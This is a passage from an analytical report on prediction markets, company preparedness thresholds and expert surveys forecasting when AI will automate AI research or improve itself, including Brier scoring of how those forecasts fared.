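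There is also some evidence against an earlier crossing. While GPT-6 Astra was still an upcoming model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical on cybersecurity. The company could have made a similar announcement if an internal model had clearly reached High on self-improvement. In any case, the forecasting question depends on the date of the report, so an unreported internal crossing would not change the answer.

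The Critical part of the Metaculus question is still open. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Earlier that year it had written of "early signs" of RSI in its systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The statements are compatible because only the September one is about fully autonomous RSI.

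### Scoring the ladder

The ladder's score depends on what its labels mean. "Before H2 2026" literally means before 1 July 2026, when the second half of the year begins. But it could also mean before that half-year ends, and the market's creator did not define it. The literal reading seems more likely, though under the other the ladder would stop at a natural point, the end of 2030. The table gives scores for the September 2025 prices under both readings.

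| Label | Price | Deadline if the label means the start of the half-year | Brier score | Deadline if it means the end | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before H1 2026 | 16% | 1 January 2026 | 0.026 | 1 July 2026 | 0.026 |
| Before H2 2026 | 20% | 1 July 2026 | 0.040 | 1 January 2027 | 0.640 |
| Before H1 2027 | 31% | 1 January 2027 | 0.476 | 1 July 2027 | 0.476 |
| Before H2 2027 | 43% | 1 July 2027 | 0.325 | 1 January 2028 | 0.325 |
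| Before H1 2028 | 46% | 1 January 2028 | 0.292 | 1 July 2028 | 0.292 |
| Before H2 2028 | 59% | 1 July 2028 | 0.168 | 1 January 2029 | 0.168 |
| Before H1 2029 | 63% | 1 January 2029 | 0.137 | 1 July 2029 | 0.137 |
| Before H2 2029 | 66% | 1 July 2029 | 0.116 | 1 January 2030 | 0.116 |
| Before H1 2030 | 69% | 1 January 2030 | 0.096 | 1 July 2030 | 0.096 |
| Before H2 2030 | 72% | 1 July 2030 | 0.078 | 1 January 2031 | 0.078 |
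| Average | | | 0.175 | | 0.235 |

Answering 50% to all ten questions would have scored 0.25. The ladder did better than that on both readings, though only just on the second. The average overstates how well the ladder did, because a single event settled every question, and the distant deadlines were easy to get right once that event came early. If the creator had added deadlines up to 2035 at prices of 80% or more, the average would have improved without any change in what traders believed about 2026.

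The price for the end of 2026 is more informative. It was 31% on the literal reading, which scores 0.476, and 20% on the other reading, which scores 0.640. Neither score is strong evidence against the market, because each comes from a single question.

The median forecasts were too late. If the chance rises evenly between deadlines, the Manifold ladder's median was late February 2028 on the literal reading and late August 2028 on the other, about 15 or 21 months after OpenAI's report. The Metaculus medians were further off. The one from 1 October 2025 put High three and a half years away, but it arrived in under 14 months. Three Manifold traders came closer than more than 40 Metaculus forecasters, though that may just be luck.

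Metaculus also asked about OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds (2025). The question had a single forecaster, whose median date for Critical was 23 April 2027. OpenAI reported that level on 3 September 2026, more than seven months earlier. This is a second forecast that was too late, but it is hardly independent of the first, because the same company made both declarations within 11 weeks, about two closely related models.

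### Google's thresholds

Google's Frontier Safety Framework of 4 February 2025 had two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches "Autonomy level 1" if it can fully automate AI R&D at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools. This threshold gets harder to meet over time, because better tools also lower the cost of research done by people. A model reaches "Uplift level 1" if it can make, or has made, AI progress substantially faster than it was in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast.

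In October 2025, Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"* had attracted four traders and Ṁ570. Its deadlines had the same labels as those in the OpenAI ladder, and their prices were 11%, 24%, 37%, 45%, 55%, 55%, 60%, 66%, 72% and 80%.

Traders priced Google's threshold almost the same as OpenAI's High, although full automation is a far more demanding standard than a good assistant. For "Before H1 2028", they gave Google's threshold 55% and OpenAI's 46%. These prices are consistent only if traders thought Google was years ahead of OpenAI or much readier to declare that it had crossed its threshold. It is more likely that they paid little attention to the definitions, since one set of questions had only three traders and the other had four.

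The same problem appears on Metaculus. The table shows the median dates for all three companies, from questions that opened in July 2025.

| Threshold | What a model has to do | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the impact of a mid-career research engineer assistant for every researcher | 16 December 2028 | 45 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI R&D | September 2031 | 45 |
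| Google, Autonomy level 1 | Fully automate AI R&D at a competitive cost | 11 February 2029 | 6 |
| Google, Uplift level 1 | Make AI progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | 24 February 2029 | 6 |
| Anthropic, Level 4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher | 14 August 2027 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Level 5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | 22 February 2028 | 2 |

The Google dates come from Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025). The forecast date for full automation at Google is more than two and a half years earlier than the one for OpenAI. The two questions' definitions differ in detail, but the people who answered them probably differed more. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which company forecasters expected to automate its research first.

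Google has not reported that any of its models crossed either threshold. In 2025 it ruled out both for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the model performed far worse than human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Google had no dedicated test for Uplift level 1, but argued that a model with such poor results could not automate or greatly speed up any significant part of the research process.

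An argument of this kind can only show that a model has not reached the threshold. RE-Bench covers only some of the skills that AI research needs, so a model could match the experts on it without being able to automate the whole process. Once models do well on the benchmark, Google needs other evidence to decide whether they have reached the threshold.

The AI forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds, now called automation and acceleration, as not reached. In October 2026, FutureSearch judged that Google was still well short of them and put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

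A year earlier, Manifold's price for that deadline had been 55% on the literal reading of the labels, or 45% on the other. The passage of time can account for the fall to FutureSearch's 31%, without any loss of confidence. On the literal reading, the ladder implied a chance of (0.55 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37), or 29%, that the crossing would come in 2027 if it had not come earlier. The other reading gives 28%. FutureSearch's estimate is close to what the Manifold traders would have expected after a year without a crossing, although with so few traders the agreement may be a coincidence.

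Only the earliest deadlines on the Google ladder have passed. On the literal reading, the outcomes for January and July 2026 are both "no", and the prices score 0.012 and 0.058. On the other reading, only the first price has an outcome so far. Those scores are good, but anyone who thought full automation unlikely in the near term would have done as well or better.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in mid-2025, a model reached the fourth level for AI R&D if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the fifth if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

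Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) had only two forecasters, so either could have moved the median by months by changing their mind. Their dates for the two levels are only about six months apart, whereas the forecasters on the OpenAI question expected almost three years between High and Critical. The Anthropic pair may have thought that an AI able to replace junior researchers would soon speed up everything else, but two people's dates are weak evidence of what people generally expect.

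Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of its research work in August 2026 under human supervision. This does not settle whether a model has reached the fourth level. An AI with that share might be able to do everything a junior researcher does while the company hands over tasks slowly, or it might do a few kinds of work very well and fail at others that every junior researcher has to handle.

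Other statements by the company are no more decisive. In a 2026 post summarised in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic judged it most likely that AI-aided engineering would keep accelerating while people stayed in control of research and development. Anthropic also limited the help that its Claude Fable 5 model gives with AI research, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Users cannot see these limits, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison notes that the company's justification refers to recursive self-improvement. The limits show that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, but in imposing them it did not report that a model had reached a particular level.

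### Ability and the decision to declare it

A price on one of these questions combines the probability that a model will have the ability in time with the probability that the company will report it in time. A 30% price could come from traders who see a 30% chance of the ability and are sure the company would report it in time, or from traders who see a 60% chance of the ability and a 50% chance that the company would report it in time.

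OpenAI's statements in 2026 show that a model's official rating can seem far below its ability. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found training settings, chosen chips and run the later stage of another model's training from a brief prompt. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence. In the system card published that day, OpenAI rated the model below the level of a mid-career research engineer assistant.

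Both cases show how much discretion OpenAI has over the rating, though neither proves that it withheld a High rating. Running a training job from a prompt is only part of a research engineer's work, and Brockman's remark was a guess about how people would see the model in a few years. But OpenAI writes the definition, chooses the tests, sets the score that counts as a sign of High ability and makes the final decision. In July 2026 it replaced older self-improvement tests, one because models were scoring near its maximum and another because some of its problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. The changes were reasonable, but forecasters in 2025 could not have known which tests would inform the rating.

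The company has reasons both to delay a High rating and to give one. The rating brings extra safeguards, which cost money and can slow research, but it also advertises an impressive model. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the threshold instead of avoiding the issue.

Caution can also lead a company to declare early that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology because it exceeded the indicative scores on three of four tests, but adds that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. If OpenAI had done the same for self-improvement, the person resolving the question would have had to decide whether treating a model as High counts as reporting that it is High. This problem did not arise with the November card because OpenAI stated that it had "determined" that the model met the threshold.

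Release schedules also affect the date a crossing is reported. OpenAI normally publishes its ratings when it launches a model, so if a model crosses the threshold between launches, the result may stay unreported for weeks or months. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have qualified, the decision not to release it delayed the report without changing what OpenAI's models could do.

Frameworks also change while questions are open. Before April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no self-improvement category. The nearest equivalent was "Model Autonomy", on which o3-mini had reached "Medium" partly because it could carry out well-specified coding tasks. A long-range question about that category would still have been open when the category was replaced. The Metaculus question on OpenAI's thresholds could have the same problem, since it is due to stay open until 2041.

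A market can avoid depending on the company's willingness to report by having someone else judge whether a model has the ability. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses OpenAI's definitions as worded in December 2023. Its creator promised to resolve it once 90% confident that a model had met one of them, whether or not OpenAI had released the model. Traders must then predict what would convince the creator, who knows much less about unreleased models than OpenAI does, rather than when OpenAI will report a crossing.

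## Market questions on self-improvement in general

Manifold users have also written questions that define self-improvement without using a company's thresholds. This spares traders from predicting when a company will publish a rating, but they must still guess how whoever resolves the question will interpret words such as "autonomous" or "explosion". Most of these markets are small too.

### Five definitions

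The strictest definition is in Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*, which requires a single AI system to improve itself three times with no human intervention between cycles. In each cycle, the system must find a change to its own training, architecture or way of running, make the change, and gain at least 5% on a standard benchmark. Picking from a menu of improvements that people have designed doesn't count, and someone independent must verify the result.

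On 25 March 2026 the prices were 12% for "before October 2026", 26% for October 2027, 44% for October 2028, 50% for December 2029, 50% for December 2030 and 61% for December 2031. Only two people had traded, for Ṁ189 in all. These prices imply no chance that the event happens in the year to December 2030 but an 11% chance in the following year. The question's text quotes the site Future Shock's forecast of July 2027, give or take six months, which is more than two years before the median date implied by the prices.

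The definition is strict about human involvement but requires only a small improvement. Three gains of 5% compound to about 16%, which a system could achieve through minor adjustments and then stop improving. It is also unclear whether a 5% gain raises a score from 60% to 63% or to 65%. A system that already scores 98% can't gain 5% on either reading.

Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* compares AI with people instead. The AI must be better at AI research than the average researcher who doesn't use AI, and able to do everything a researcher does, including having new ideas, brainstorming with colleagues, debugging and writing papers. It only has to be better in one branch of the field. In March 2026, with 44 traders, the price was 60% for "before 2030", 69% for 2035, 84% for 2040 and 91% for 2100.

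One trader thought the brainstorming requirement was pointless and proposed judging the AI by its output. Under the criteria as written, an AI that produced record-breaking algorithms but couldn't brainstorm with colleagues would fail. Another trader sold their whole position because the criteria were subjective.

Three judges will decide Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* by reviewing the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. A paper passes if a person gave an AI agent one broad goal and let it do the rest, from reading the literature to writing up the findings. The person's whole contribution should fit into fewer than ten short instructions. A paper fails if someone steered the work throughout, even if the AI did 80% of the typing. The question resolves to "yes" if at least ten papers pass. In March 2026 the price was 11%, with 25 traders.

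The title is misleading, because research done in the first half of 2027 can't affect the answer. The market's creator has a $1,000 bet on "no" with Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara. If the stakes are equal, Jaff's side is profitable on average only if the chance of "yes" is above 50%, so at least one person probably disagrees strongly with the market's 11% price.

Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* is much broader. It resolves yes if AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most mental work), enters a rapid cycle of self-improvement, vastly exceeds people in most domains and profoundly affects society. The improvement need not be fully autonomous. In January 2025 the price was 59%, with 12 traders. By October 2025 it had risen to 78%, after three more people had joined and traders had exchanged only another Ṁ125.

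The fifth question, Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?*, has two main conditions. Within some five-year period before 2040, better software must make AI at least 100 times more capable for the same spending on hardware, an average factor of only about 2.5 a year. By the later part of that period, AI must also be doing a large majority of the mental work of AI research, with 50–80% as a rough guide. If it's unclear whether software or extra chips drove the progress, the question should resolve to "no". The price in February 2026 was 66%, with seven traders and Ṁ187 traded.

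| Event | Human involvement allowed | Who decides | Price | Date of reading | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three self-improvement cycles before December 2029 | None between cycles | Manifold, after independent verification | 50% | 25 March 2026 | 2 |
| AI better than the average AI researcher before 2030 | No rule | Market's creator | 60% | March 2026 | 44 |
| Half of the top 20 AI papers of December 2026 mostly autonomous | Fewer than ten short instructions per paper | Three judges | 11% | March 2026 | 25 |
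| Intelligence explosion before 2035 | Limited assistance | Market's creator | 59%, later 78% | January and October 2025 | 12, later 15 |
| Software intelligence explosion before 2040 | Goals, direction and a minority of the research | Market's creator | 66% | February 2026 | 7 |

### Whether the prices fit together

An AI that vastly exceeded people in most domains would almost certainly be better than the average researcher in at least one branch of AI research. An intelligence explosion before 2035 should therefore be no more likely than a better-than-average AI researcher before 2035. Yet the market probability was 78% for the explosion in October 2025 and 69% for the researcher in March 2026.

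If both prices had been available at once, a trader could have bought "yes" on the researcher question for 69 and "no" on the explosion question for 22. The pair would have cost 91 and paid at least 100 unless an explosion happened without a better-than-average AI researcher. The profit is nearly safe, but it comes to only about 1.1% a year if the trader has to wait until 2035, so few people have a reason to correct the prices.

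The two explosion markets can be consistent. Prices of 78% for any intelligence explosion before 2035 and 66% for a software one before 2040 imply at least a 12% chance of an explosion before 2035 that doesn't meet the software definition, perhaps because new chips drive it or its cause is unclear. The seven traders in one market and the 15 in the other may not have had this in mind.

The 66% price for a software explosion before 2040 looks high next to the 84% chance traders gave that AI would be better than the average researcher before then. If a software explosion requires such an AI, the two prices imply about a 79% chance of an explosion before 2040 given that the AI arrives by then (0.66/0.84). That is a bold estimate, because full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion and a late arrival would leave little time for one.

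Which event the markets price as more likely also depends on the deadline. For the start of 2030, the three-cycle event is about ten points less likely than the better-than-average researcher. For the start of 2035, linear interpolation between the nearest deadlines puts the three-cycle event at about 84%, 15 points above the better-than-average researcher. This is not a contradiction, because neither event strictly requires the other, but the definitions don't explain the reversal. The most likely explanation is that nobody compared the two sets of markets, one of which has just two traders.

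The researcher ladder also has an odd shape. If AI has not overtaken the average researcher by 2030, the prices imply a 22.5% chance that it will in the next five years, then 48% in the five years after that, and only 6% in the whole of the 2040s. It is hard to think of a reason for this particular sequence, although a forecaster could believe that progress will speed up or that it will run into an obstacle.

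### What a change of wording does

No two of these markets differ in only one clause, so their prices can't show the effect of a single clause. Two other Manifold questions give an idea of how large the combined effect of several differences can be. Both are about AI improving AI with roughly 2025-level technology. One asked whether there would be "major progress" towards this during 2025, and was priced at 74% in September of that year. The other, *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?*, was priced at 16% in February 2026.

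The GPT-5 question had 190 traders and Ṁ80,000 of trading, far more than any of the five markets above. It requires several steps of clear improvement, with later versions better than earlier ones at making further improvements. Gains that soon level off don't count. The process may use only a little extra software and less than 3% of the computation used to train GPT-5. The price hardly moved in 15 months. Manifold showed 15% in November 2024, with 178 traders, and 14% in April 2025, with 187.

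By comparison, the three-cycle question does not require later versions to be better at improving AI. A system could meet its conditions with three unrelated improvements, although most people would say that the "recursive" part was missing.

An invented example shows how each clause in a market question lowers its price. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an AI system improves itself three times in a row by some date, with or without a little human help. If it does, there is a 70% chance that nobody intervened between the cycles. If nobody intervened, there is an 80% chance that an independent body verifies this in time. Requiring no human intervention lowers the probability from 60% to 42%, and also requiring verification lowers it to about 34%.

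The same arithmetic also works backwards from the actual price for December 2029, which was 50%. To justify that price, anyone who accepts the 70% and the 80% would have to give the loosest version of the event an 89% chance (0.50/0.56). A trader who finds 89% too high must either think the two clauses are very easy to satisfy or conclude that the price is too high.

Verification could be difficult because AI companies keep most of their training methods secret. An outsider would need to see how a model made each change and whether an employee stepped in. The question could stay unresolved for years after a company completed the three cycles.

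Traders don't always read the resolution criteria carefully. On the question about an explosion before 2035, one trader complained that the criteria left out improvement with human involvement, then admitted to having read too quickly after another pointed to the line that allows limited human assistance. In a market with 12 traders, one such misreading can affect the price.

The choice of judge matters most when the facts are hard to observe. A published paper rarely shows how many instructions its authors gave an AI, so the three judges of the December 2026 papers would have to rely on what the authors tell them. The rules also don't explain how to choose the "top 20", and in March two of the three judges had not yet been named. The 11% price therefore partly reflects traders' guesses about who those two would be.

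### Questions that have come due

Manifold's *Major progress will be made on building AI systems* is based on one of ten predictions for 2025 by Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures. It resolves to whatever Toews decides in a later review, even if the market's creator disagrees. The market's probability was 50% in January 2025, with 13 traders, and 74% in September, with 20 traders. A single purchase of Ṁ500 had at one point raised it from 71% to 80%.

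In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked the prediction "Right", which means "yes" under the market's rules. Toews cited three startups whose systems had written research papers that passed blind review at AI conferences, two at workshops and one in a main conference. OpenAI had also said it was working on an automated researcher, and investors had funded several new companies devoted to self-improving AI. In the same entry, Toews wrote of recursive self-improvement that "no one has gotten this to work yet".

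The 50% price scores 0.25 and the September price of 74% scores 0.068. A judge who wanted to see AI systems building better AI systems could have ruled "no", and the September price would then have scored 0.548. The traders forecast Toews's verdict well, but that is weak evidence that they can forecast self-improvement.

Toews was not generally a lenient judge, and marked five of the ten predictions wrong. One of the five was that robotaxis would win at least 10% of the ride-hailing market in five American cities. They reached that share in three cities and had 8% and 6% in two others, which Toews called close but not enough. The prediction of "major progress" set no such threshold. When a prediction is this vague, the person who made it can honestly mark it right on evidence that would not persuade a sceptic.

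Questions about "intern-level" engineering have proved harder to settle. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024) is a market on when an AI will be able to do the machine-learning work of an intern. The creator's test is whether they could use the AI instead of hiring an intern. The AI should turn a paper into a rough working program, tune the settings of an existing model, compare two algorithms, draw graphs and avoid beginners' mistakes, such as testing a model on its own training data. It doesn't have to invent algorithms, write fast low-level code or manage training across many machines.

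On 9 May 2026, more than four months after the first deadline, the question was still open. Its 32 traders priced "by 1 January 2026" at 75% and the next three years at 78%, 86% and 86%. Since the first date had passed, the 75% was the traders' estimate of the chance that the creator would decide AI had been good enough by then, rather than a forecast about technology.

The later prices imply that if AI was not good enough by the start of 2026, there was only a 12% chance that it would become so during the year. Traders probably thought that a creator who was not satisfied with the AI of 2025 might never be satisfied, or might never return to settle the question. They are unlikely to have expected such slow progress on a fairly modest set of tasks.

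The question about GPT-5 was also overdue to be settled. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and under the rules the market would close as soon as someone could evaluate it. Six months later the price was still 16%. OpenAI did not rate any model even High on self-improvement until November 2026, so it is very unlikely that GPT-5 could improve itself in the sense required. Anyone who bet on "no" would still have had to wait for the creator to settle the question.

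The question may have no clean answer, because it applies only if its creator decides that GPT-5 was as big an advance on GPT-4 as GPT-4 was on GPT-3. The market's price after August 2025 is therefore poor evidence about AI, even though this was the most popular market on self-improvement, with a stable price and nearly 200 traders.

### Questions drawn from the AI 2027 scenario

Another approach is to ask about each part of a detailed scenario. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a story in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion and an arms race between the United States and China. Metaculus built a series of questions on the story's main milestones in AI capabilities, the arms race and government oversight. The authors advised on the questions, and Metaculus invited readers to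 suggest more.

Separate questions show which parts of a scenario fail. They also guard against a common mistake, which is to think a detailed story likely because each step follows naturally from the last. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is only about 17%, so a forecaster can think each step likely and still expect the whole scenario not to happen. Part of a scenario can also happen without the rest. For example, AI could automate research in 2027 without any of the politics in the story.

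The user-written Manifold question *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) asks whether AI will be better than every living person at coding by January 2027. After a clarification in April 2025, the AI must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing and monitoring systems, except for work specific to AI research. The AI 2027 scenario matters mainly because its AI agents speed up AI research, but an AI that was useless for AI research could still satisfy the question.

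In a copy of the page from July 2025, a purchase of just Ṁ10 moved the price from 39% to 45%. Another trader bet on "no" and explained, "If Yes we are doomed therefore no". This is an informal version of the argument that a contract is worth less if it pays out only in a world where money is useless.

### Real money on an AGI announcement

Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi appears to have a contract on self-improvement. Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), a listing of Polymarket contracts, showed two under the "Artificial Intelligence" tag on 27 April 2026. One was about a moratorium on data centres and the other about whether OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had achieved AGI. Because so little of their trading concerns AI, the exchanges have little commercial reason to add a technical question that would be slow to resolve.

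The AGI contract is the nearest substitute, though OpenAI could announce AGI without having automated its research, or the reverse. On 27 April it cost 16 cents on Polymarket. Kalshi had a similar contract with three deadlines, and that month Solflare's trading page for it, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, listed prices of 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. For the deadline that both exchanges offered, the prices were one point apart. Traders using real money on these almost identically worded contracts agreed far more closely than Manifold's traders did across differently worded questions.

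If the announcement has not come before 2027, Kalshi's prices imply a 13% chance that it comes that year. The equivalent figure for 2028 and 2029 together is 24%, or about 13% a year. Traders who expected AI to speed up its own development might have put the yearly chance higher in later years. These traders apparently didn't expect such a speed-up, or they thought OpenAI's willingness to make the announcement would not depend much on what its models could do.

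Polymarket's price had fallen to 13 cents in May, with about $77,000 traded. By 3 June the total traded was $78,330, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). ClearMarket, which grades contracts on how clearly they will resolve, gave this contract a C. The contract's rules list several sources of evidence but don't cover what happens if the sources disagree.

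That gap soon mattered, when Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that he believed the model met the bar for AGI. Days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI very poorly defined and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term. Traders holding "yes" could argue that Brockman, as the company's president, had made the announcement, while those holding "no" could reply that a personal opinion at a press briefing isn't a company announcement, especially when the chief executive rejects the term.

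Betting continued after Brockman's remark, and Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still treated the announcement as an open question for bettors on 7 September. That doesn't show whether the price rose or fell, so the contract is not a usable measure of how traders reacted to the remark.

Share prices offer a rough comparison. On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that Astra had achieved AGI. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while the cloud company CoreWeave rose 15% and the investment group SoftBank rose 2% (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The analyst Gil Luria attributed the gains to these companies' dependence on OpenAI, which had regained the lead in AI after about a year. If he is right, investors were reacting to OpenAI overtaking its competitors, and could have done the same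 without any mention of AGI.

The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the models were "astounding" but had absolutely not achieved AGI. He had informally tested GPT-5.6 by asking it to move old playlists between music services. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. GPT-5.6 predates Astra, so the test is weak evidence about Astra, but it illustrates why many informed people can disagree when a company announces AGI.

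### Markets on a pause

A pause in AI development could delay automated research no matter how capable the models are, so any forecast with a date includes a guess about pauses, even if unstated. Markets on a pause differ widely in what counts as one.

One of the broadest questions, on Kalshi, resolves "yes" if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses the development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The terms set no minimum length, so halting one small project for a few days could be enough. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price of 13% in early June 2026 for a pause before 2027, and listed The New York Times as the source that decides the outcome. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* recorded a copy of the market's page that showed $27,258 traded.

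Neither employees of the four companies nor anyone with inside information may trade on the contract. The ban is fairer to other traders, but it excludes the people most likely to know that a company is about to pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* makes the general point that insider trading hurts traders but should make prices more accurate.

Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* was priced at 25% in May 2026, with three traders. It covers more companies than Kalshi's contract, since it counts any major technology company worth more than $100 billion or with revenue above $50 billion. Either a pause or a "meaningful limitation", such as a delayed product, qualifies if the company gives safety as its main reason. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra might qualify if the person resolving the question accepts a private company's valuation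 as its market value. The decision would settle Kalshi's contract only if OpenAI had also paused development or research.

A stricter Metaculus question required OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to announce, before 2026, a pause on all training runs above a certain size, though a pause of any length would still count. On Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, 57 traders put the chance at 12% in May 2025. None of the three companies announced such a pause in 2025, so the forecast scores 0.014.

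Only the most strictly worded question about a pause describes an event that would clearly change when AI research is automated. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025), a collection of questions with 248 traders in all, asks about a pause of at least a month. The pause counts only if frontier companies agree with one another not to advance AI's capabilities, so a month without new model releases is not enough. Such an agreement could delay the whole field, whereas a pause at one company would leave its competitors free to continue.

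Most of the events that would settle the broader questions would delay a single company by days or weeks, so a price of 13% or 25% on one of those questions is little help in deciding how far to move a forecast date for automated research.

The likely timing of a long pause matters as well as its probability. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* (Faster, Please!, July 2026) suggests that prediction market prices could be a sign of a slowdown, though its author doubts that governments will regulate AI heavily. If fear of self-improvement causes a pause, it is most likely to come when automation looks close.

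Suppose that without any pause there is a 40% chance that AI automates research before 2029. If there is a 25% chance of a pause long enough to prevent this, regardless of how fast AI progresses, the chance of automation before 2029 falls to 30%. Suppose instead that companies pause only when automation is near, and do so in half of the cases where it would otherwise arrive before 2029. The chance of a pause is then lower, at 20%, but the chance of automation before 2029 falls further, to 20%.

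## Expert panels and surveys

Many markets on research automation have only a handful of traders, who picked the question because it interested them. Survey organisers, by contrast, choose their respondents and can put the same question to hundreds of people. Respondents tie up no money and can explain their answers. But they lose nothing by answering carelessly, and a question's wording can shift their answers by decades.

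### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, a team from the research group AI Impacts and several universities, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

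The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions on specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

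The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, people who answered in years put the 50% point 17 years away, around 2040, while people who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away, around 2057. This suggests that date ladders, which ask for probabilities at fixed dates, should produce later medians than questions that ask for a year.

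The survey also asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct. But the median respondent saw only a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster within two years of machines being able to do every task, and a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at all professions. Within 30 years of that point, the figures rose to 80% and 60%.

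These answers had hardly changed since AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2016, when the last figure was 50% and the others were identical. But the expected date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, and then to 2047 a year later, after the launch of ChatGPT. AI researchers had apparently changed their minds about when very capable AI would arrive, but not about how quickly it would then improve itself.

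### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A one-off survey can go out of date within a year, as that jump shows. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, instead surveys the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy researchers.

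The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its broad milestone is AGI, defined here as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

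Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a median date of 2050 and the superforecasters gave 2047.

People often quote such dates without stating the assumption. The table accounts for it in the experts' forecasts by multiplying each probability by 80%, which treats the median views as if one person held them all.

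| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. An expert with these views would therefore put the chance of AGI, in this sense, by 2050 at less than 50%.

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists rate the impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the participants,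 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Because the question is about impact, the results do not show whether the panel's date for AGI has moved.

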